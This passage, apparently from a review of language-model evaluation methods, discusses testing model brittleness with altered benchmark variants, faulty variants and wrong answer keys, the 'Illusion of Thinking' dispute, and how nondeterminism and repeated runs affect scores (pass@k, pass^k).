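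Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger comparison with three GPT models and 263 people. They moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed the new alphabet with each problem. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75.4% right, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about as well with the altered alphabets as with the ordinary one, while the models' accuracy fell, most sharply with symbols. On the hardest problems, people got 26.0% right and GPT-4 19.5%, and reordering the letters made little difference to either.

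Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the altered alphabets test counting as well as analogy. In their view, a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the new order, and language models are bad at counting through a list. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to look up the positions, its accuracy rose to about the level of the 196 people they compared it with. By their count, it solved 40 of 60 problems in which letters were one place apart and 30 of 60 in which they were two places apart. GPT-4 got nine out of ten problems of one type wrong, and in those nine it had not used code to find the spacing of the letters, which supports their explanation.

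However, some of the gain may have come from reasoning rather than from the ability to count. Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 without the tool to give only the answer, while GPT-4 with the tool could reason at length first.

Lewis and Mitchell answer that solving these problems requires knowing only which letter comes next, not that "b" is the sixth letter. When they asked GPT-4 directly for the next or previous letter in an altered alphabet, it was right at least 97% of the time. This weakens the counting explanation but doesn't refute it, because a full problem requires several such steps and the model had to answer without writing any of them down.

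Another of their results is harder to explain by counting. The task was to fill the gap, normally at the bottom right, in a three-by-three grid of numbers that follow a pattern. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people scored 71.5% on the original grids and 77.1% on the changed ones. GPT-4 correctly located the gap in all nine checks, so it could apparently parse the format.

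On either account, the GPT models without code were brittle at the letter task, because they lost accuracy under a change that people handled easily. The accounts differ on the cause. If the models failed because of counting, a code tool is a reasonable remedy, and the failure is weak evidence of how they handle other analogies. If they had learned a procedure tied to the ordinary alphabet, they should fail in similar ways wherever the material is unfamiliar.

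Newer models differ widely. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five of them 1,200 problems each, using the same shuffled alphabet as Webb and colleagues. GPT-5.4 solved 99.2% of the problems when letters were one place apart and 97.3% when they were two apart. Kimi-K3 solved 90.5% and 85.3%, and GLM-5.3 solved only 58.7% and 29.5%. People in the earlier study had solved 51.5% of the two-place problems. Long and colleagues do not report giving the models a code tool, so the best current model seems to have overcome the difficulty, whatever its cause.

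The weaker scores are hard to interpret because Long and colleagues did not test the ordinary alphabet, so a low score may reflect low ability rather than brittleness. The answer key is also debatable for some problems. Several models did worst at repairing a sequence with one wrong letter, and GLM-5.3 got 7% of the two-place versions right. GPT-4 with code had earlier got all 20 of its repair problems wrong, but 16 of those answers followed a different rule that also fitted the example.

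### Removing the right option

Multiple-choice tests allow an easier edit. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether this was now the right choice, and 68 questions went into the test.

| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced |
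|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% |

When "None of the other answers" replaces the right answer, a solver has to be confident that every remaining option is wrong, rather than just find the best one. A doctor who can find the best option might hesitate to rule out all the rest. Bedi and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a model that reasons through the case should score the same on both versions because the clinical reasoning is the same. The study has no human comparison, and no control in which "None of the other answers" replaces a wrong option, which would show whether the models simply avoid that phrase. Scores fell much less for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length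 before answering, but with 68 questions DeepSeek-R1's drop amounts to only six answers.

The swap can also miss some memorisation. If the new option takes the old one's place in the list, a model that has memorised only the letter of the answer will still answer correctly.

### Changing the method a problem needs

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared edits that leave a problem's method of solution intact with edits that make that method fail. Twelve PhD students wrote a simple and a hard variant of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of American competition problems. In the simple variant, which usually has different numbers, the original method still works. In the hard variant, a small edit means that the solver needs a more difficult method. The correct answer changes in both. A second annotator checked every answer, and the researchers rechecked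 each problem where o1-mini's answer differed from the key.

In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three of them are picked at random, and the task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people and 10 ways to pick three neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three give presentations in a set order, and the task is to find the probability that the first presenter sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must now also sit in the middle of the three, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36.

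The models had to work without code, because a brute-force search program can solve many of the problems. The table shows their accuracy in per cent, and the last column shows how many percentage points it fell from the original problems to the hard variants.

| Model | Original | Simple | Hard | Loss on hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 14.3 |
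| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.2 | 82.8 | 67.0 | 21.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.8 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 27.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 25.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 55.2 | 34.4 | 22.6 |
| NuminaMath 7B | 43.7 | 40.1 | 17.2 | 26.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 41.9 | 41.9 | 26.5 | 15.4 |
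| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 37.3 | 33.3 | 13.6 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 | 26.5 |
| Mathstral 7B | 36.6 | 36.2 | 14.7 | 21.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.6 | 27.6 | 11.8 | 15.8 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 26.2 | 28.7 | 14.3 | 11.8 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.1 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 15.4 |
| MAmmoTH2 8B | 12.9 | 17.9 | 7.5 | 5.4 |

On average, the models lost 2.5 points on the simple variants and 19.9 on the hard ones. A tester who used only simple variants would have found no problem with o1-mini or o1-preview. Simple variants do catch cruder memorisation. On problems from the part of MATH that developers use for training, MetaMath fell from 32.3% on the originals to 7.3% on the simple variants. All 18 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of these losses describes only older models.

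The hard variants are designed to be harder, so even a model with no memorised methods would lose points on them. To separate memorisation from ordinary difficulty, Huang and colleagues looked at problems where a model had solved the original or the simple variant but failed the hard one, and compared the failed solution with the solutions to the easier versions. They attributed an error to memorisation if the model assumed a condition that the edit had removed, applied the old technique without checking that it still worked, or gave the kind of answer the old problem asked for. They attributed arithmetic slips, missed cases and gaps in knowledge to ordinary difficulty.

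An estimated 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's came from memorisation, based on 20 errors read in this way. These estimates are rough, since o1-mini's 8 cases out of 20 are compatible with a true share from about 19% to 64%. O1-mini failed 56 hard variants after solving an easier version. If 40% is right, a memorised method explains about 22 of those failures, or 8% of the benchmark, and ordinary difficulty explains the rest.

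The errors also vary from run to run. Huang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the round-table variant 20 times. It failed ten times, and in about three of those failures it treated the new condition as the old one. O1-mini solved another hard variant in 15 of 20 runs. In the other five it listed every solution, as the original problem had asked, although the variant asked for the smallest.

Having a program count how often a model gives the original problem's answer to the changed one would miss most of these errors, though it would be much quicker. Only 9 of o1-mini's 60 wrong answers on the hard variants matched the original answer, and for most models the share was below 10%. A model can apply the original method to the new numbers and get an answer that is wrong for both problems.

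Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This raised nearly every model's score on the simple variants. On the hard variants, o1-mini solved 24 problems it had failed without this addition, but failed 24 it had solved. They conclude that the original solution both helped and misled the model. Some of these 48 reversals are probably due to chance, though, given how much o1-mini's answers varied between repeated runs.

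### Checking the reasons as well as the answer

Reading a model's solutions can also reveal right answers that it reached for the wrong reason. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when language models look for vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could exploit. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labelled a function as vulnerable but blamed the wrong line and described the line containing the flaw as good practice. A programmer who trusted the report would have repaired the wrong line and left the flaw in place.

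The main test used 114 real vulnerabilities, each before and after the developers repaired it. The repair changes the correct verdict from "vulnerable" to "not vulnerable". Ten models, including Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, gave a verdict and a root cause for every sample under two prompts. GPT-5 then compared each stated cause with a reference that human experts had verified. Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with a cause that did not match the reference.

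Human reviewers checked 400 of GPT-5's judgements and disagreed with 9% of its mismatches and 1.5% of its matches. If those rates hold for the correct verdicts, the corrected figure is about 29%. Some mismatches may still be unfair to the model, because real code can contain more than one flaw, and a model that found a different one in the vulnerable version would count as wrong.

The models together got 52.5% of the verdicts right, when guessing would get 50% because half the samples were vulnerable. The best models had F1 scores of around 60 to 65% for detecting vulnerabilities, below the 67% that a program would score by calling every sample vulnerable. Many of the correct verdicts were probably lucky. This makes the study weaker evidence of brittleness, which requires good performance to begin with, but it shows why models' reasons are worth checking. Guesses at a yes-or-no question are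 right half the time, while a model is unlikely to name the right cause by luck.

A stricter test scores each vulnerable function together with its repaired version. Even Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 classified both versions correctly in fewer than 30% of pairs. A model that has learned to associate certain kinds of code with danger will flag both versions, because the repair often changes only a few lines.

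Checking a model's reasons also makes rewording tests more informative. Lu and colleagues took 100 small practice programs with known flaws, removed comments and names that gave the flaw away, and rewrote the code without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables. They scored models on whether they got both the verdict and the cause right. With the basic prompt, the models' F1 scores fell by an average of 26.7 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 69.1% to 22.9%. When the prompt named the type of flaw to look for, the average drop was 14.5 points, and Claude Sonnet 4's score rose.

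A model may not have reached its answer in the way its written explanation describes. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a plan for a study of medical reasoning, notes that its grading scheme rates the steps a model writes down, not whether those steps reflect its internal computation. A wrong explanation is good reason to distrust a correct verdict, but a model that explains its answer soundly may still get the next variant wrong.

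## Checking that a failed variant is the system's fault

A system can fail a variant because the variant itself is faulty. The table shows five possible faults in variants of the question about a train that leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:40.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| The edit changes the meaning | "Leaves at 14:10" becomes "leaves after 14:10", so the journey takes less than two and a half hours |
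| The variant is harder | The times become 51,000 and 60,000 seconds after midnight |
| Two answers are defensible | The times become 2:10 and 4:40, so the journey could take two and a half hours or fourteen and a half |
| The variant has no solution | The arrival time is missing |
| The answer key is wrong | The key for the original question gives three hours, and every variant keeps it |

The same faults occur in school mathematics tests, where a supposedly irrelevant sentence may be relevant, and in agent tasks that are impossible to complete.

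### How many reported failures are real

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) checked a large set of reported failures by hand in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They first searched 1,024 papers for metamorphic relations, such as the rule that a paraphrase should not change the answer, and collected 191. They implemented 36 of these for four tasks: answering questions about a passage, natural language inference, rating how positive a text is, and naming how two things in a text are related. They then ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2.

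On average, 18% of tests ended in a violation, meaning the model's answers broke the relation. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14%, and Hermes 2 the highest, at 21%. Violation rates varied far more between relations, from 0% to 80%, than between models. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

The researchers manually checked three violations drawn at random from each combination of model, task and relation, over 900 in all (the paper gives both 937 and 967), and judged 62% of them to be real failures. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) adds that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. Every combination contributed equally to the sample, so a relation that models broke in 80% of tests counted no more than one they broke in 1%. The 62% is therefore not the share of real failures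 among all the violations.

Most false alarms came from edits that changed the text too much or too little. One edit meant to add a typo turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, a misspelling that many people would also struggle to read. Whether an edit is fair can also depend on the task. Changing "great" to "superb" in a film review shouldn't affect an answer about the plot, but it may rightly raise a score for how positive the review is.

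Other false alarms arose when the testing program compared the answers. It scored how similar two answers were in meaning and counted them as equivalent if the score was above 0.8. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms occurred because the program counted "unknown" and a similar reply as different answers. In naming relations, 24% occurred because more than one answer was right. Charles II, for example, was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

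The program, LLMorph, is available for others to use. Its makers illustrate it with a passage stating that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque. Asked which geological features glaciers form, GPT-4o answered "unknown", but it changed its answer to "cirque" when the program added random spaces. Extra spaces shouldn't change the answer, whichever one is right. Cho and colleagues consider "unknown" correct, arguing that cirques form glaciers and not the other way round. In fact glaciers do carve cirques, although the passage doesn't mention it.

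Rerunning a failed test does not reveal whether the variant was faulty, because a garbled question stays garbled in every run. Cho and colleagues repeated all 99,099 failed tests nine more times. Of the real failures, 21% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the failures caused by a faulty edit.

They also compared their method with ordinary testing against an answer key. The table gives the approximate share of all tests with each outcome.

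| | Original answer matches the key | Original answer does not match |
|---|---|---|
| **Relation holds** | 53% | 27% |
| **Relation broken** | 11% | 10% |

Ordinary testing found more failures. The metamorphic tests missed 27%, probably because a model that gets the original question wrong often gets the variant wrong in the same way. But they also found 11% that the answer key could not reveal, since it covers only the original question. Both figures are too high, because the 11% includes false alarms and the 27% includes acceptable answers that did not match the key. When the task was to name relations, the models' answers failed to match the key in 87% of tests, probably more because many answers were acceptable than because the models made many mistakes.

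In the magazine column *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) attributes the false alarms to the ambiguity of language. Earlier studies of older language software found similar problems, with false-alarm rates as high as 57%. If a paraphrase changes the meaning of a question, the variant is unfair no matter how good the model is.

Testing a better model can even raise the proportion of failures that are false alarms. Suppose 40 of 1,000 variants are faulty and every model fails all 40. If an older model also fails 60 sound variants, 60% of its 100 failures are real. If a newer model fails only 10 sound variants, 20% of its 50 failures are real. But newer models may also write cleaner variants. In this study Hermes 2, the weakest of the three models, wrote the more complex ones.

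### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known dispute over unfair variants began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). In it, Apple researchers tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on four puzzles that can be enlarged by adding pieces. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

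On every puzzle, the models' accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

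In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiments. If the boat holds three people, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the models scored zero for failing to solve such puzzles. Lawsen also argued that models cut their answers short when the list of moves grows long. Several models almost always succeeded when asked instead for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, though Lawsen ran few trials.

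The objection that some puzzles were unsolvable is correct, and the revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* includes only River Crossing puzzles with fewer than six pairs. It also drops Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, where length could be a problem.

Length does not explain the failures on smaller puzzles. Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move, so a Tower of Hanoi solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, and the models could use up to 64,000. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models stopped early to save space. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came at around move 40 of 255, and saving space doesn't explain an illegal move. The models' success at writing programs that solve the puzzle is also weak evidence that they can carry out the moves, since the program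 is a standard textbook exercise that a model may remember.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so it never had to write a long answer. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. In River Crossing, the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty. The model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

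The revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* still reports that models fail River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with puzzles of that kind, so only some models fail this way. The failure at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi has held up better.

It is less clear whether that failure counts as brittleness, because a longer puzzle gives a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that gets 99% of its moves right, with errors falling at random, will solve the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time ($0.99^{31}$) but the eight-disk puzzle only 8% of the time ($0.99^{255}$). *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) reports abrupt drops across nine puzzles with newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. Utsho and colleagues treat an abrupt drop as a sign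 of pattern matching rather than real reasoning. But a constant rate of small errors also produces an abrupt drop under the formula used above, which their paper includes for the Tower of Hanoi.

A constant error rate probably isn't the whole explanation either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle nearly every time. If it succeeded in 95% of attempts, the same error rate per move would let it solve the eight-disk puzzle about 66% of the time. But almost none of the solutions it tried while reasoning about puzzles with eight or more disks were correct.

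### Wrong answer keys

Variants built from an existing benchmark also inherit its mistakes. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed from the exam benchmark MMLU. Other checks have since used their corrected collection, MMLU-Redux, as a reference.

EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a preprint dated December 1, 2026, in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder looked for further errors in MMLU's answer key. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer and the key gave a different one. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. MMLU-Redux had already covered 34 of the 69, and 29 of the errors were new.

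One question is about what happens to US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. The answer key lists both as falling. The models all answered that only net exports fall, which is correct because the purchase raises consumption by as much as it lowers net exports.

Wrong keys matter more as scores approach 100%. Of the keys to the 5,406 questions, at least 2.1% were wrong: the 85 that MMLU-Redux had corrected and the 29 new errors. A model that answered every question correctly would therefore score no more than about 97.9%. If a model's errors are spread evenly, wrong keys account for about 5% of the answers marked wrong when it truly gets 70% of the questions right, and about two-thirds when it truly gets 99% right.

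In a rewording test, a wrong answer key can also hide brittleness or reverse the result. A model that answers correctly under every wording scores zero each time and looks consistently unable to answer. If one rewording causes it to give the wrong answer listed in the key, its score goes up.

Agreement among models helps find suspect keys, but it misses many wrong ones. The models did not unanimously disagree with the key on 51 of the 85 errors that MMLU-Redux had already corrected. Agreement also does not prove that a key is wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that 13 to 22% of unanimous answers on three medical tests were wrong according to the keys. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models both got an image question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64 to 74% of the time, compared with 26 to 27% if their errors had been unrelated.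 Someone with the relevant knowledge therefore still has to decide whether a suspect key is wrong.

Many suspect questions have more than one reasonable answer rather than a wrong answer key. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited questions from a medical benchmark, and a second reviewer tried to defend each answer Claude had challenged. Of the 107 questions that all 12 models in the study had missed, 65 remained in doubt, and 46 of those were ambiguous or had another equally defensible answer. Removing every doubtful question raised each model's score by two to three points but barely changed the models' ranking. Faulty questions may therefore matter less for ranking models than for measuring how close a model is to a perfect score.

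### A procedure for checking variants

Before testing a system, someone should solve the variants without seeing the intended answers. A program can do this for some puzzles, and a short search would have exposed the impossible River Crossing cases. For written problems, *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) offers a more thorough method. In each of seven rounds, three fresh instances of Claude Opus 5.5 solved 60 stories between them from the text alone and listed their objections. From the second round on, the author fixed every ambiguity or gap the readers found. In the last round, no objection could have led a careful reader to a different answer. But Claude Opus 5.5 had also drafted the stories, so the readers may have missed the same problems as the writer.

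People should then review at least a sample. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) give a good example of this stage in *FaithformBench*. They tested systems that translate steps of mathematical arguments into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They altered 12,784 correct steps to make them false, then looked for translations that were true, which meant the system had silently corrected the error. The test is unfair if the altered step is still true, so three language models judged the altered steps and accepted 97.8% on average. Four people labelled a sample of 219 and agreed with one of the model judges, GPT-5.2, on 95.9%. Removing the rejected steps changed none of the main scores by more than 0.01.

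The agreement figure is less impressive than it looks. Two judges who each accepted 97.8% of the steps at random would agree 95.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the FaithformBench audit, people rejected only two of the sampled steps that GPT-5.2 had accepted. This result is more useful than the agreement score, and it suggests that GPT-5.2 accepted few faulty variants.

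Testers should also report how well the human reviewers agree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when people disagree, combining their labels often makes a model judge appear as good as a person, or better. If reviewers can't agree whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning, the tester should treat that paraphrase as doubtful, whatever the majority decided.

A human baseline helps to separate brittleness from added difficulty. If people's accuracy falls from 90% on the originals to 80% on the variants, and a system's falls from 90% to 60%, about 20 points of the system's loss need another explanation. This correction is rough because people and models find different things hard. Even a small group can show whether a puzzle is solvable. *MentisOculi* (2026) tested five PhD students on Rush Hour, a sliding-vehicle puzzle, and used their response times to measure difficulty.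 Two of the five were authors who knew the task, so the results show what skilled people can do rather than how most people would perform.

Where possible, testers should choose variants that people solve about as quickly and accurately as the originals. Counting pieces or moves is not enough to judge how hard a variant is, as the River Crossing puzzles with 100 pairs showed.

Sorting failures by cause after the test helps show which ones are the system's fault. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) did this for 5,823 failed runs by 18 models. Wrong answers made up 95%, refusals 3%, answers cut off by a length limit 2%, and faults in the testing software 0.1%. Even rare faults mattered, because a model got credit for a family of variants only if all 16 runs succeeded. Scoring rules can distort results more. In *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026), changing only how the scorer handled unreadable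 answers moved accuracy by up to 22 points.

Finally, testers should report results both with and without the doubtful variants. They need to check the variants the system passed as well as those it failed, since removing only failed ones can only raise the score. The medical audit guarded against this by mixing in 60 questions that every model had answered correctly, without telling the auditor which they were, and the auditor flagged none of them.

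## Repeating runs to separate brittleness from chance

If a system answers a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, the wording may have caused the error, or the system may just have answered differently that time. A tester can tell which only by running each wording more than once.

### Why the same input can give different answers

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software running it then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random that choice is. At higher temperatures the software picks unlikely tokens more often, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. In practice, answers still vary at temperature zero, but many testers run each question only once because this setting should make the model repeat itself exactly.

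The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. The differences inside a language model are far smaller, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On different settings, "have" was more likely, by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model chose it instead and every later token followed a different text.

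Researchers disagree about what changes the order of the additions. Yuan and colleagues point to the many parallel threads in a graphics chip (GPU), which may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines counters that a GPU multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times gives exactly the same result every time. The company blames batching instead. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums, so the answer one user gets can depend on how busy the server is. According to a forum summary of the post, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the company ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs. After engineers made the calculation independent of batch size, all the outputs matched.

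Changing the batch does not always change the output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a trial that ran one prompt in five batch settings, and only the batch of eight produced a different text, starting at the 58th token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that rounding shifts a token's probability noticeably when that probability is between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all when it is close to 0 or 1. Long answers contain more tokens in that middle range, so they are more likely to change.

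The effect on scores can be large on a small benchmark. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. One model's accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across these combinations. If all 30 answers had been independent coin tosses, the standard deviation would have been about 9.1 points, so this estimate is probably too high. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 removed all the variation on the AIME, but a tester who uses a commercial model over the internet can't choose how the provider does its arithmetic.

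Scores on small benchmarks also vary widely when random word choice is switched on. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small models 20 times each on three sets of mathematics problems, changing only the random seed. Scores varied by up to 15 points on the 2024 AIME. (They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but independent errors on 30 problems can't produce a standard deviation much above 9, so the larger figures are probably ranges.) Several training methods reported to improve a small model scored within the range of the original model's repeated runs. They recommend averaging at least ten runs.

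### Why one run per variant is not enough

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving an item, whatever the wording. If a tester runs the original once and a paraphrase once, the two results will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). On a benchmark of 100 such items, about 42 results would change even though the wording had no effect. Average accuracy is steadier because gains and losses partly cancel, but the difference between two single runs would still have a standard deviation of 6.5 points, so a five-point drop would be very weak evidence of brittleness.

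Single-run results can't separate brittleness from chance, however they are analysed. If a model tries each wording of an item once and gets half of them right, it may solve the same half every time or every wording half the time, and the marks look the same either way. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat their estimate of the variance due to wording as only an upper limit.

A simple check is to run the originals twice and count how many marks change. If 30 marks change between two runs of the originals and 34 change between the originals and the paraphrases, wording explains few of the changes. The check is also useful at temperature zero, where random word choice is switched off, because rounding may account for some of the changed results that Faghih and colleagues found at that setting.

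### Several runs of several wordings

To measure how wording affects results on individual items, a tester needs to run several variants of each item, each several times. Suppose two models each attempt one item in five wordings, ten times per wording. The table shows how many of the ten runs succeeded for each wording.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
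| **Model A** | 10 | 10 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 70% |
| **Model B** | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 70% |

A model with a steady 70% chance of success on each run would succeed three times or fewer in only about 1% of sets of ten runs. Model A did that poorly on two of the five wordings, so the wording almost certainly matters for Model A, while Model B's results look like chance.

To turn this into a number, let $\hat p_j$ be the share of successful runs in wording $j$, let $s^2$ be the sample variance of these shares across wordings, and let $K$ be the number of runs per wording. Even if wording has no effect, the shares will differ a little by luck, so the tester subtracts the amount that luck would produce:

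$$\hat V_{\text{wording}} = s^2 - \frac{1}{K-1}\,\overline{\hat p_j(1-\hat p_j)}$$

The bar means an average over the wordings. For model A, $s^2$ is 0.135 and the correction is 0.011, which leaves 0.124. For model B, $s^2$ is 0.005 and the correction is 0.023, which leaves −0.018. A negative result means the wordings differ by less than chance would usually produce, so the tester should report no detectable effect. With a single run per wording, $K-1$ is zero and the formula is undefined.

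More runs don't make up for having few items. If a tester draws $I$ items at random, writes $W$ wordings of each and runs each wording $K$ times, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{V_{\text{item}}}{I} + \frac{V_{\text{wording}}}{IW} + \frac{V_{\text{run}}}{IWK}$$

Repeating each wording more times reduces only the error from run-to-run variation. Suppose the variance is 0.10 between items, 0.05 between wordings of the same item and 0.06 between runs of the same wording, and the tester can do 1,000 runs. With 100 items, five wordings and two runs, the average score has a standard error (typical chance error) of 3.4 points. With 20 items, five wordings and ten runs, the standard error is 7.5 points. Using more items is better for estimating overall accuracy, but using more runs per wording is better for finding which wordings make the system fail on which items.

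The order of the runs also matters. If a tester runs all the originals in the morning and all the variants in the evening, a change in server load or an update to the model could look like an effect of wording. Alternating between originals and variants avoids this.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Testers summarise repeated runs with two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a system solves an item with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, then for that item

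$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

The benchmark's score is the average over its items. Two systems with the same ordinary accuracy can differ greatly on these measures.

| System | One run | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 90% of items | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Solves every item 90% of the time | 90% | 99.99% | 66% |

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits a programmer who can ask for four programs, test them all and keep one that works. Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, suits a company whose agent issues refunds, because the bad attempts take effect too. Pass^k is calculated by raising each item's success rate to the kth power and then averaging across items. Suppose two systems both score 90% overall, but one solves the same 90% of items every time and the other solves every item 90% of the time.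 Raising the overall 90% to the fourth power gives 66% for both, which is wrong for the first system, whose pass^4 is 90%.

A tester who has $n$ runs of an item, of which $c$ succeeded, can estimate pass^k by asking what share of the possible selections of k runs contain no failure:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With five successes in six runs, there are 15 ways to choose four runs, and five of them leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power gives 48%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average.

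### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* in November 2026 to test whether models answer easy questions correctly every time, even when the questions are changed slightly. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. In one prompt, the model must look at a picture and count the coffee mugs in front that aren't steaming.

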